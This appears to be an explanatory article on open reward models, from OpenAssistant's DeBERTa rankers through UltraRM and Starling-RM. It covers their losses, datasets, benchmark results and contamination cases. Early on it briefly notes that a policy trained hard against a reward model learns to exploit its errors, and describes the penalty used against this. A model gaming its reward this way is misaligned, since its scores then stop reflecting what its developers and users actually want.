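# Open reward models from OpenAssistant's DeBERTa rankers to Skywork-Reward-V2

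## What is a reward model, and what does releasing one make possible?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and rates how good the answer is, usually with a single number. Developers use these ratings to train large language models. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can also use the scores to pick the best of several drafts or remove poor examples from a dataset. Most reward models are themselves language models with a small change at the output end.

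Reward models became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers first developed on simulated robots and Atari games and later applied to text. For years, outsiders had few reward models to examine. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, say this scarcity is why little research exists on what reward models contain. Starting in early 2023, volunteer projects, universities and companies published reward models that anyone can download.

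### Where the reward model sits in RLHF

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-step method OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. In the first step, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts paired with such answers.

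For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor then ranked four to nine answers from the model. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so nine answers yield 36. Each is called a preference pair and consists of a prompt with two answers, one marked as chosen (better) and one as rejected (worse). The team fitted a reward model to these pairs.

In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, answered prompts from a third set of about 31,000. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) shifted the policy towards answers with higher scores. This step needs a score for every answer the policy tries, far more than 40 people could supply, so the reward model is used in their place.

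A reward model has errors, and a policy trained hard enough against it will learn to exploit them. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward, equal to a constant β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the fine-tuned starting model. This lowers the reward for a high-scoring answer if the policy had to move far from the starting model to produce it.

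The results made the method famous. Contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues also said plainly that the reward model had mostly captured the preferences of their contractors and researchers, not human values more broadly.

Developers now have an alternative to RLHF when a program can check an answer, for example by comparing a final number or running unit tests. They can train on that verifiable reward instead of a learned model's scores. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) make the usual argument for keeping reward models, that simple rules often cannot express what people like about an answer.

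### Turning a language model into a scorer

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, at each position. Its output layer uses that list to score every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. To make a classifier reward model, developers replace this output layer with one that returns a single number. The pretrained model underneath is called the backbone.

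In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes the usual reward model as a language model backbone with a small linear layer that reads the hidden state at the last token, often an end-of-text marker. By that token, the backbone has processed the whole prompt and answer. If the hidden state has 4,096 entries, the new layer has little more than 4,096 weights. Scoring an answer takes little compute because it requires only one pass through the network and generates no text. The reward model also doesn't have to be the same size as the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model throughout, partly to save compute and partly because training a 175-billion-parameter one could be unstable.

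The training labels are a harder problem, because nobody has written down that an answer deserves a 1.2. The contractors only recorded which of two answers was better. The bridge from comparisons to scores is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, with $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry model sets the probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer to

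$$P(y_c > y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

Suppose the reward model scores the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected answer 0.2. The difference is 1.0, the preference probability is 0.731 and the loss is 0.313. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would fall to 0.269 and the loss would rise to 1.313.

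| Score of chosen answer | Score of rejected answer | Difference | Preference probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| 11.2 | 10.2 | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | −1.0 | 0.269 | 1.313 |

The slope of the loss with respect to the difference is the probability minus one. Its magnitude is 0.731 for a pair scored in the wrong order by one point, but only 0.269 for a pair scored in the right order by one point, so training mostly corrects the pairs that the model still gets wrong.

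The loss also doesn't account for how much better the chosen answer was. For its Llama 2 models, Meta added a term that required a larger gap between scores when the labelers' preference was stronger. According to Lambert, Meta dropped the term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains at scale.

### Scores have no zero

The first two rows of the table give the same loss, although every score in the second row is ten points higher, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Adding a constant to every score therefore leaves the loss unchanged, and the constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, as long as both answers to a prompt get the same one. The loss doesn't determine a zero point, so Ouyang and colleagues had to set one before the reinforcement learning step by shifting the scores until the contractors' demonstrations averaged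 0.

The Bradley–Terry loss trains only comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so a score of 3 for a poem and 2 for a proof does not mean that the poem is better. Raw scores from two different reward models can't be compared either. Lambert's book gives an example with scores for four answers to each of five prompts, from which five answers are selected for training. Taking the top answer for each prompt uses only comparisons that the loss has trained. Taking the five highest scores overall picks two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth, and relies on comparisons between prompts. Scores for different prompts may well end up on a roughly common scale because the backbone is shared, but the loss does not ensure it.

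### Accuracy and best-of-N

The standard test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one, measured on pairs it was not trained on. Only the order of the two scores matters, so a margin of 0.01 counts as much as a margin of 5. Random scoring gets 50%.

The top of the accuracy scale is less clear than the bottom because people disagree about which answer is better. InstructGPT's training contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on labels from four groups of contractors and tested them on a fifth, accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for the groups used in training. The models predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor would have, and a much higher score on the same kind of data would be suspicious. Lambert,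 Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, put the ceiling on older test sets at 60 to 70% because of similar disagreement. Their own test, the Allen Institute for AI's RewardBench, uses pairs where one answer is better for a reason that people can check, such as a bug in the other answer's code.

Best-of-N is the simplest way to use a reward model. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This does not change the policy. If developers then fine-tune the policy on the selected answers, Lambert calls the process rejection sampling.

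Picking the best of many answers is harder for a reward model than ordering two. Overrating an answer in a pair gets at most one comparison wrong, but in best-of-N sampling with 64 answers, a single bad answer with an inflated score can be picked over all the others, and a larger N makes such an answer more likely to appear. Decent pairwise accuracy is therefore weaker evidence than it looks of how well a model will do in best-of-N. It is weaker still for reinforcement learning, where the policy keeps moving towards whatever scores well.

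### Other kinds of reward model

Classifiers (also called scalar or discriminative reward models) are the most common kind, but a model can score answers without a scoring layer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains the policy on preference pairs with no separate reward model, and its subtitle describes the resulting language model as "secretly a reward model". A generative reward model writes its judgement as text, often with reasoning, before it gives a score or a choice. LLM-as-a-judge is the version without special training, where someone prompts a general chat model to compare answers.

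The implicit reward of a DPO model is

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $\pi$ is the model after DPO training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before it, and β is a constant from training. In words, an answer scores well if training has made it more likely. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become twice as likely earns 0.069 from the first term, and one that has become half as likely earns −0.069. The quantity $Z(x)$ is hard to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels whenever two answers to the same prompt are compared. This is the missing zero again, here doing something useful.

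The formula needs both the DPO model and its reference model, so Lambert and colleagues could score a DPO model on RewardBench only when its reference model was also available. A developer who publishes only the final version of a chat model therefore hasn't published everything needed to compute its reward.

### What outsiders can do with the weights

A reward model is open-weight if anyone can download the trained model, and open-data if its training data is public as well. With the weights alone, a university group with no budget for human labelers can train its own policy against the model's scores or use them for best-of-N sampling. It can also study the reward model itself, and such studies have produced some of the more uncomfortable findings about these models.

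Christian and colleagues took ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters from the January 2025 RewardBench leaderboard and used each to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" That meant about 256,000 answers for models built on Google's Gemma and about 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3. The rankings differed sharply between models with similar training, even between models from the same developer. In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, "LOVE" scored highest at 4.56, while "blacks" scored −9.25, near the bottom with "killers" and "massacres". The team found that low scores for words naming identity groups were systematic. It suspects a side effect of training against harmful text, because such words often appear in answers that labelers reject. That explanation is plausible, but the scores alone cannot confirm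 it. One-token answers also differ from the whole paragraphs the models were trained on, although the team found similar biases in longer sequences.

Part of the difference between reward models comes from the language models they are built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama favour words about agency (roughly, acting and achieving), while those built on Gemma favour words about communion, or ties to other people. The same tilt appeared in the instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models used to build the reward models, and in the pretrained versions of those models. One of the paper's two methods treats the difference between the two language models' probabilities as an implicit reward, much as the DPO formula does. Tracing the bias this way required access to the underlying language models as well as the reward models.

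Another common way to explain a reward model is to list attributes in advance, alter answers along each one and watch how the model's preference changes. This can miss preferences that depend on attributes outside the list. *RewardExplainer* (2026) tries to find biases that nobody thought to test for, and then use them to repair the reward model. It trains a second model to propose reasons why the reward model ranked one answer above another, and uses feedback from the reward model to make those reasons more faithful.

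### What takes the data as well

A model's weights do not show what data it was trained on. This matters for test scores because a high score may reflect memorization if the training data included the test questions, an overlap called contamination.

The clearest case of contamination was found because the training data was public. The Chinese company Skywork had published the roughly 80,000 preference pairs behind its first reward models, which were then among the best on RewardBench. Nathan Lambert, who had led the work on the benchmark, searched Skywork's prompts and RewardBench's for shared runs of seven or more words. His note *MagPie RewardBench Contamination* lists the matches for each part of the benchmark, including 233 in the mathematics part. He traced them to one set of prompts in Skywork's data, which a Llama model had generated, and called the contamination unintentional. He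 also released a cleaned copy of the data. Skywork then removed 4,957 pairs for its second version and retrained.

The company released the weights of its next generation, Skywork-Reward-V2, but not the data. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Wang (2025) doubted some of the scores and, without the data, had to test them indirectly. He deleted a formatting instruction from one set of test questions. This should have made no difference, but accuracy fell by 13.6 points for the top model and by only about 5 for others in its family. The drop suggests that the top model had fitted the wording of the test. It cannot show whether the test questions were in the training data, and Wang says the result is not conclusive.

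He also sees a bad incentive for developers to withhold their data, since they can then climb the same leaderboard with less risk that someone will find the kind of problem found in Skywork's first dataset. He grants that companies can have ordinary business reasons to keep data private. As a modest first remedy, he proposes that leaderboards label every entry as open-source (his term for models with public data), open-weight or closed, so that readers know which scores they could check.

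## What were the first widely used public reward models, and how good were they?

On 1 February 2023, a contributor to OpenAssistant uploaded the reward model *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAssistant was a volunteer project to build an open chat assistant like ChatGPT. The model had an MIT licence, which allows commercial use. Its Hugging Face page later showed 18,792 downloads in one month, and developers were still using it as a baseline in 2026.

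OpenAssistant's page *Reward model trained from human feedback* gives results for five rankers. The developers used Stability AI's A100 chips.

### Why a small encoder

The rankers start from Microsoft's DeBERTa and Google's ELECTRA, two families of language models called encoders. An encoder computes the hidden state at each token from the text on both sides, whereas a chat model uses only that token and the ones before it, because it has to predict what comes next. An encoder can't write an answer one token after another, but even its hidden state at the first position reflects the whole prompt and answer, so the scoring layer can use that state as its input.

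OpenAssistant gave no reason for picking encoders, but they suit the task. A reward model only has to return a number, so its backbone doesn't need to generate text, and developers had been using encoders to classify text for years. Encoders also need little compute. The v2 ranker has 435 million parameters, about a fourteenth as many as the reward model behind InstructGPT. EvalForge's *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model*, a 2026 model with an even smaller DeBERTa backbone, needs about 40 milliseconds per answer on an ordinary processor, and training it took only one consumer graphics card.

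The drawback is that EvalForge trained its model on at most 512 tokens of prompt and answer combined. In 39% of its test pairs, at least one answer and its prompt together exceeded that limit, so the end of the long answer has no effect on the score.

### Four borrowed datasets

OpenAssistant trained the v2 ranker on four public datasets that other people had made:

- WebGPT comparisons, from OpenAI. A version of GPT-3 that could search the web wrote two answers to a question, and a person judged which was better.
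- Summarisation feedback, also from OpenAI. People chose between two summaries of the same text, often a Reddit post.
- Synthetic instruction pairs, made with the open language model GPT-J.
- Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. These are pairs of replies from conversations with an AI assistant, with labels for which reply is more helpful or less harmful.

The project's own conversations, which it published later in 2023, are not among them.

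OpenAssistant reported pairwise accuracy, in percent, on pairs it had held out from each dataset:

| Ranker | Anthropic | Summaries | WebGPT | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deberta-v3-large-v2 | 69.25 | 71.47 | 61.57 | 99.88 |
| deberta-v2-xxlarge | 66.74 | 73.27 | 58.67 | 99.77 |
| deberta-v3-large | 55.62 | 72.23 | 61.13 | 99.94 |
| deberta-v3-base | 54.51 | 66.84 | 59.07 | 99.85 |
| electra-large-discriminator | 54.33 | 68.66 | 59.30 | 99.85 |

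The near-perfect scores on the synthetic data are the least informative results here. OpenAssistant warned that the chosen and rejected answers probably differ in some surface pattern that makes the better one trivial to spot. For example, if one model had written all the chosen answers and a weaker model all the rejected ones, a ranker could score 99.9% by recognising the writer, without using the instruction. The developers did not identify the pattern, but five rankers of quite different sizes scored within 0.17 points of one another, which is consistent with their suspicion.

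In the Anthropic column, v2 beat the older deberta-v3-large by almost 14 points, most likely because the older ranker never trained on Anthropic's data. An earlier card with the same title, OpenAssistant's *Reward model trained from human feedback*, covers deberta-v3-large and has no Anthropic score, and OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-base* lists only the other three datasets. However, the wording of the newer card implies that all the models used the same data. If the older ranker didn't train on Anthropic's data, its 55.62% measures how well training on web answers, summaries and synthetic instructions carried over to predicting which of two chat replies people preferred, and the result was barely better than chance.

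Disagreement among people limits the scores on the human-labelled sets. If seven in ten labellers would prefer answer A to answer B, and the dataset records one labeller's choice, the best a ranker can do is always pick A, which scores 70% on average. Lambert and colleagues give a ceiling of 60 to 70% for older test sets, including the Anthropic and summarisation data, so v2's 69.25% on the Anthropic data may be close to the maximum. The range is rough, since three of the five rankers passed 70% on summaries.

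No ceiling was given for WebGPT. All five rankers scored between 58.67% and 61.57% on it, and the largest, deberta-v2-xxlarge, came last. Either noisy labels or questions too hard for any of these models would produce that pattern.

### What OpenAssistant thought the rankers were for

OpenAssistant proposed three uses for its reward model: evaluating question-answering systems, supplying the reward in RLHF, and detecting toxic replies by ranking them. The earlier model card listed only the first two.

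In the example code for toxicity, someone just out of jail asks for suggestions about the future, and the ranker has to score a kind reply above "Go back to jail you scum". The scores have no fixed zero point, so a single score isn't enough to identify a toxic reply. Anyone who wants a toxicity filter must supply an acceptable reply for comparison or find a threshold by experiment.

### Reward models from the project's own conversations

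Meanwhile, more than 13,500 of the project's volunteers were writing and grading conversations. Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues (2023) released the resulting 161,443 messages, in 35 languages, and 461,292 quality ratings in *OpenAssistant Conversations*. The conversations form trees, because each message can have several replies. Volunteers ranked the assistant replies to the same message, and the project merged conflicting rankings with a variant of Tideman's method, a rule for counting ranked votes. The merged ranking yields preference pairs, as InstructGPT's rankings did.

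The volunteers were unrepresentative of the general population. In a survey with 270 responses, 89.1% identified as male and the median age was 26. A small number of very active users also contributed a large share of the messages.

In April 2023 the project uploaded reward models built on Pythia, a family of open generative language models from the research group EleutherAI. OpenAssistant's *oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b-epoch-2.5* (2023) has 1.4 billion parameters, and its *oasst-rm-2-pythia-6.9b-epoch-1* (2023) has 6.9 billion. This time the company Redmond AI provided the training compute for the project's models, while Stability AI and Hugging Face paid for running them.

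Köpf and colleagues trained their reward models on rankings of human-written messages, whereas OpenAI had used rankings of its own model's answers for InstructGPT. This matters because a reward model in RLHF has to score the policy's answers, and a language model makes different mistakes from a volunteer who is trying to be helpful. OpenAssistant used the rankings of human-written messages because it was already collecting them for quality control.

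RLHF raised the Vicuna chat benchmark rating of the project's 30-billion-parameter assistant, built on Meta's LLaMA, from 979 to 1068. But its score on HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, fell from 0.20 to 0.15. Köpf and colleagues suspected that using rankings of human-written answers at least partly explained why they did not see the uniform improvement OpenAI had reported, and they planned to collect rankings of model answers to check.

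### SteamSHP and PairRM

Stanford NLP's *SteamSHP-flan-t5-large* (2023) came out in the same month as the v2 ranker. Kawin Ethayarajh, Heidi Zhang, Yizhong Wang and Dan Jurafsky built it on Google's FLAN-T5 language model, in versions with 780 million and 3 billion parameters. They trained it on preferences from 18 Reddit communities, such as askculinary and legaladvice, and from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data.

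SteamSHP reads two answers together and outputs the letter A or B. To score a single answer, a user puts it in slot A, leaves slot B empty and takes the probability of "A" as the reward. That probability is almost always between 0.8 and 1.0 because almost any answer is better than an empty one, but it can still be used to rank answers. Stanford NLP's model card *SteamSHP-Large* reports that scoring answers separately lowers accuracy by only half a percentage point compared with showing the model both at once.

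The Stanford team trained on 125,000 of its 392,000 examples, dropping some because they were too long. It also filtered the Reddit data, keeping at most five pairs per post and only those in which readers had preferred one comment at least twice as strongly as the other. This filtering worked better than training on everything. The smaller SteamSHP model averaged 72.0% across the Reddit communities and Anthropic's helpfulness data, ranging from 66.6% on baking to 82.3% on social science. The test left out about a tenth of the available examples, which exceeded the length limit. OpenAssistant had suggested using its ranker to spot toxic replies, but the Stanford team warned against using SteamSHP this way because it had learned which answers are helpful, not which are harmful.

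PairRM is closer to the OpenAssistant ranker. Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023), of the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Southern California, released it on 10 November 2023 as part of their *LLM-Blender* project. They used the same DeBERTa-v3-large backbone and trained on six datasets, including all four of OpenAssistant's. But PairRM takes two answers together and scores each relative to the other. The developers argue that this helps it detect subtle differences, and they credit part of its accuracy to the encoder processing text in both directions. Best-of-N takes more computation with this method, because comparing every pair of ten answers takes 45 passes, while a ranker that scores answers separately needs ten.

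On the MT-Bench set of human judgements, LLM-Blender reported 59% agreement for PairRM, compared with 63.87% for GPT-4 and 34.26% for random guessing. This was a strong result for a model with 0.4 billion parameters, and one reason to think small encoders might be enough.

### How they did on later tests

In 2024 Lambert and colleagues ran all of these models on RewardBench. The table gives the overall score and three of its parts: Chat Hard (trick questions and answers that subtly miss the point), Safety (when to refuse) and Reasoning (mathematics and code).

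| Reward model | Overall | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant Pythia 1.4B | 69.5 | 48.7 | 65.3 | 77.5 |
| OpenAssistant Pythia 6.9B | 62.2 | 37.3 | 57.7 | 58.6 |
| PairRM | 59.2 | 52.2 | 40.1 | 49.0 |
| OpenAssistant deberta-v3-large-v2 | 54.3 | 22.8 | 75.1 | 34.0 |
| SteamSHP-XL | 49.4 | 36.8 | 29.0 | 38.4 |

The best model in the 2024 paper scored 89.0. The v2 ranker's overall score is close to chance, but its category scores are not. It scored 22.8% on Chat Hard, which means it preferred the wrong answer more than three times out of four. Random guessing would have done far better, so the ranker must have been following a misleading cue, such as a polished style. Its Safety score is the highest of the five, which gives some support to OpenAssistant's third proposed use. Training on Anthropic's harmlessness data can't fully explain that score, because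 PairRM was trained on the same data and got 40.1%.

The smaller Pythia model, with 1.4 billion parameters, beat the larger one by more than seven points, and Lambert and colleagues listed it as one of the two leading small models. Judging by the models' names, the smaller one trained for 2.5 passes over its data and the larger for one, so size is not the only difference between them. The smaller model also scored more than 40 points higher than the DeBERTa ranker on Reasoning, where the right and wrong code may differ by a token or two.

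*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test in which the reward model mostly has to pick one right answer out of four, so guessing gets 25%. EvalForge quotes a score of 32.0 for the v2 ranker from the official leaderboard, while the top score in the paper was 84.1. The ranker got 50.3% on mathematics and 38.5% on factuality, but did hardly better than guessing on staying on topic (27.7%) and following precise instructions (26.9%).

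Its Safety score of 36.7% is far below its 75.1% on the first RewardBench, but much of the drop comes from the format. A ranker that independently picked the right answer in 75% of pairwise comparisons would rank it above all three wrong answers only 42% of the time. The prompts also differ, so readers can infer little from the two scores about whether the ranker judges safety better or worse than it first seemed to.

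EvalForge also tested the v2 ranker on 1,987 pairs from UltraFeedback, a later dataset with preferences labeled by a language model. The ranker scored 60.1%. EvalForge's own model, which has fewer than half as many parameters and was trained on other UltraFeedback pairs, scored 70.3%. On RewardBench 2, EvalForge's model scored lower than the ranker, at 25.3.

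## How did UltraRM and Starling-RM replace human labels with GPT-4's?

By the autumn of 2023, developers could build reward models from much better open language models than OpenAssistant had used, but they still trained them on mostly the same human labels. OpenAI's summarisation data dated from 2020, its WebGPT comparisons from 2021 and Anthropic's conversations from 2022, so the answers in them came from models that were already old. The datasets were also narrow. WebGPT had fewer than 20,000 pairs, all answers to questions, and the summaries averaged 37 tokens. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) attributes the problem to money, time and the limits of what human labellers know.

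AI feedback was the cheaper alternative to human labels. A strong language model compares or grades the answers, and developers train the reward model on the results. Anthropic introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) in 2022. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024) found that RLAIF performed about as well as RLHF on summarisation and on helpful and harmless dialogue.

Two open projects used GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, to label their data. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the open-source group OpenBMB released UltraRM in September 2023, and a team at the University of California, Berkeley, released Starling-RM in November.

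### How the Tsinghua team built UltraFeedback

Cui and colleagues trained UltraRM on UltraFeedback, a dataset they built from 63,967 prompts in six public datasets. They took 20,000 from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and 10,000 each from UltraChat and Evol-Instruct, two sets of machine-written instructions. They drew a wide range of language tasks from FLAN. They also used every question in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and the training questions from FalseQA, which rest on false premises.

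UltraFeedback includes all of TruthfulQA, so TruthfulQA is no longer a clean test for any model trained on UltraFeedback. The team removed 48 overlaps with three chat tests it planned to use and advised other researchers to check UltraFeedback against their own tests.

For each prompt, the team drew four models at random from a pool of 17 and had each write an answer. The pool ranged from GPT-4 and Google's Bard to small open models such as Alpaca-7B, and deliberately included several sizes of the same model, such as Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Models from one family tend to write in a similar style, so if some of their answers are poor, a reward model can't learn to treat the style itself as a sign of a good answer. OpenAssistant had suspected that its synthetic pairs allowed this kind of shortcut. To vary the answers further, the team gave each model a randomly chosen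 principle to follow, such as truthfulness.

GPT-4 then rated each answer from 1 to 5 on four aspects:

- instruction-following
- truthfulness
- honesty, meaning whether the answer expresses doubt where it should
- helpfulness

A single rating from a language model can be erratic, so the team described what each score meant, put all four answers in the same request and asked GPT-4 to explain each score. GPT-4 gave four ratings to each of 255,864 answers, just over a million in total. In a separate pass, it read each answer alone, wrote a critique and gave an overall score. The team used the critiques to train a second model, UltraCM, that writes feedback instead of returning a number.

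### From four ratings to a reward model

Cui and colleagues made preference pairs by averaging each answer's four ratings and marking the answer with the higher average as chosen. The four answers to each prompt form six pairs, so the prompts could have yielded about 384,000. UltraFeedback has 340,025, and the rest were presumably ties.

Truthfulness counts no more than the other three ratings in the average. Suppose one answer gets 5 for instruction-following, 2 for truthfulness, 4 for honesty and 5 for helpfulness, and another gets 3, 5, 4 and 3. The first averages 4.0 and the second 3.75, so training teaches the reward model to score the less truthful answer higher.

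The size of the gap matters too. UltraRM's loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with the margin that Meta had used for Llama 2:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\big).$$

Here $m$ is the difference between the two answers' ratings, rescaled to between 0 and 1. A pair scored 1.2 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.313 without a margin, but 0.474 with a margin of 0.5, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. For datasets that record only which answer won, $m$ is zero.

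UltraRM still used human preferences for about 55% of its 749,702 training pairs. The team combined UltraFeedback with 198,556 pairs from Stanford's Reddit data, 118,263 from Anthropic's helpfulness data and 92,858 from OpenAI's summarization data. They then trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for one pass over the combined data.

Cui and colleagues also trained one version on UltraFeedback alone, and another in which GPT-4's single overall score replaced the average of the four aspects. This makes it possible to see roughly what each ingredient contributed. The table gives accuracy, in percent, on pairs labelled by people:

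| Reward model | Anthropic helpful | WebGPT | Summaries | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM | 71.0 | 65.2 | 74.0 | 73.7 |
| UltraRM, UltraFeedback only | 66.7 | 65.1 | 66.8 | 68.4 |
| UltraRM, overall scores | 71.0 | 62.0 | 73.0 | 73.6 |
| OpenAssistant deberta-v3-large-v2 | 67.6 | – | 71.8 | 53.9 |
| Llama 2 70B helpfulness model (closed) | 72.0 | – | 75.5 | 80.0 |

WebGPT is the fairest of the four tests, because no version of UltraRM trained on it. Adding 410,000 human-labelled pairs raised accuracy on WebGPT by 0.1 points. The human data added between 4 and 7 points on the other three tests, but those tests come from the same sources as the human training pairs. Most of UltraRM's accuracy on unfamiliar data therefore seems to come from GPT-4's labels.

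OpenAssistant's small ranker shows the same pattern. It had trained on Anthropic's data and the summaries, and it beat the UltraFeedback-only model on both with a thirtieth of the parameters. On Reddit, which it had not trained on, it was almost 15 points behind. OpenAssistant had also trained its rankers on WebGPT, but they all scored below 62% on it. UltraRM's 65% suggests that noisy labels were not the only thing that limited OpenAssistant's rankers, although the two teams may have tested on different pairs.

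Using GPT-4's overall scores lowered the WebGPT score by 3 points. Cui and colleagues suggest that four specific questions may get better judgements than one vague one, or that GPT-4 may be more consistent when it rates four answers side by side. The two versions differ in both respects, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

### Better answers, according to GPT-4

For best-of-N, the team drew 16 answers per prompt from its own chat model, UltraLM-13B, and tested them on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares each answer with one from OpenAI's older text-davinci-003. A single answer won 76.53% of the time, the better of two won 84.64% and the best of 16 won 91.54%, so about half of the gain came from adding the second answer.

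Training UltraLM with PPO against UltraRM's scores raised its average win rate on three chat tests from 52.9% to 69.7%, slightly above the 67.7% of the much larger Llama 2 70B Chat. Its average on nine standard tests of knowledge and reasoning rose by only one point, so PPO had mostly changed how the model answered.

GPT-4 supplied the training labels and then judged the results, so part of the gain could come from the model learning to match GPT-4's preferences. The team had three students judge some of the same comparisons. On the 266 where at least two agreed, the PPO model's average win rate was 64.3% according to the students and 67.3% according to GPT-4. These averages are close partly because larger disagreements on individual test sets cancel out. The students gave the model a win rate of 46.3% on UltraChat prompts and 68.1% on Evol-Instruct, compared with GPT-4's 61.0% and 57.1%.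 The improvement looks real, but GPT-4's figures don't reliably measure its size on any one test.

The students often disagreed with each other, so their labels were not a very firm standard. Across 400 comparisons with ties allowed, any two students agreed 54.7 to 58.1% of the time, while GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time on average. By this measure, replacing one student with GPT-4 does not reduce agreement, and GPT-4 is much cheaper.

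### Starling-RM and the loss over a whole ranking

The Berkeley team asked GPT-4 for a ranking instead of ratings. Its dataset, Nectar, has 183,000 chat prompts with seven answers each. Devine (2024) reports in *Are You Sure?* that the prompts came from public datasets, that the answers came from models including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct, and that GPT-4 ranked each set of answers once. The prompts and answers are all in English.

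Ranking K answers to a prompt yields K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons. With seven answers, the best beats six others, the second-best beats five, and so on, for a total of 21 pairs. Over 183,000 prompts, this gives the 3.8 million comparisons that The Decoder reported.

Instead of splitting its rankings into pairs as InstructGPT's developers had, the Berkeley team used a loss over the complete ranking. It is based on the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two answers. The model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The judge first picks the best of all K answers, then the best of those left, until one remains. With the answers numbered from best to worst, the probability of the ranking is

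$$P(y_1 > y_2 > \dots > y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}},$$

and the loss is its negative logarithm. When K is 2, this is the Bradley–Terry loss again.

If three answers have scores of 2, 1 and 0 and are ranked in that order, the probability of picking the first from all three is 0.665, and the probability of then picking the second from the remaining two is 0.731. Their product is 0.486, which gives a loss of 0.721. Splitting the ranking into three pairs gives probabilities of 0.731, 0.731 and 0.881, and the losses for these pairs add up to 0.753.

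The numbers are close, but the pairwise version counts some information twice. If A beat B and B beat C, the ranking already implies that A beat C, yet the split loss treats this as a third independent comparison. For seven answers, it counts 21 comparisons, while the ranking model has six choices. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that both methods converge on the right scores with enough data and that the full-ranking loss is more efficient, meaning its estimates vary less for the same large amount of data. The proof assumes that the judge chooses as Plackett–Luce describes and that training adjusts only the scoring layer on a fixed backbone. In practice, training usually adjusts the backbone too, so the full-ranking loss is worth trying but isn't guaranteed to help.

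In the same paper, Zhu and colleagues warn that a policy that simply picks the answer with the highest fitted reward can remain well short of the best policy, no matter how much data the reward model was trained on, because some kinds of answer hardly appear in the comparisons and their scores are unreliable. The remedy is to be pessimistic about such answers, which they say can be done with a penalty during policy training, like the one in InstructGPT.

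### What Starling-LM gained

The first Starling-RM had 7 billion parameters. PromptLayer's *Starling-RM-7B-alpha* lists Llama 2 7B Chat as its backbone. The Berkeley team used the reward model to train the policy Starling-LM-7B-alpha, starting from the open chat model OpenChat 3.5. They used advantage-induced policy alignment, an algorithm related to PPO, instead of PPO itself.

Zhu, Frick and colleagues, in *Starling-LM-7B-alpha*, report these scores before and after:

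| Test | OpenChat 3.5 | Starling-LM-7B-alpha |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (chat, out of 10) | 7.81 | 8.09 |
| AlpacaEval (chat, % wins) | 88.51 | 91.99 |
| MMLU (knowledge, % correct) | 64.3 | 63.9 |

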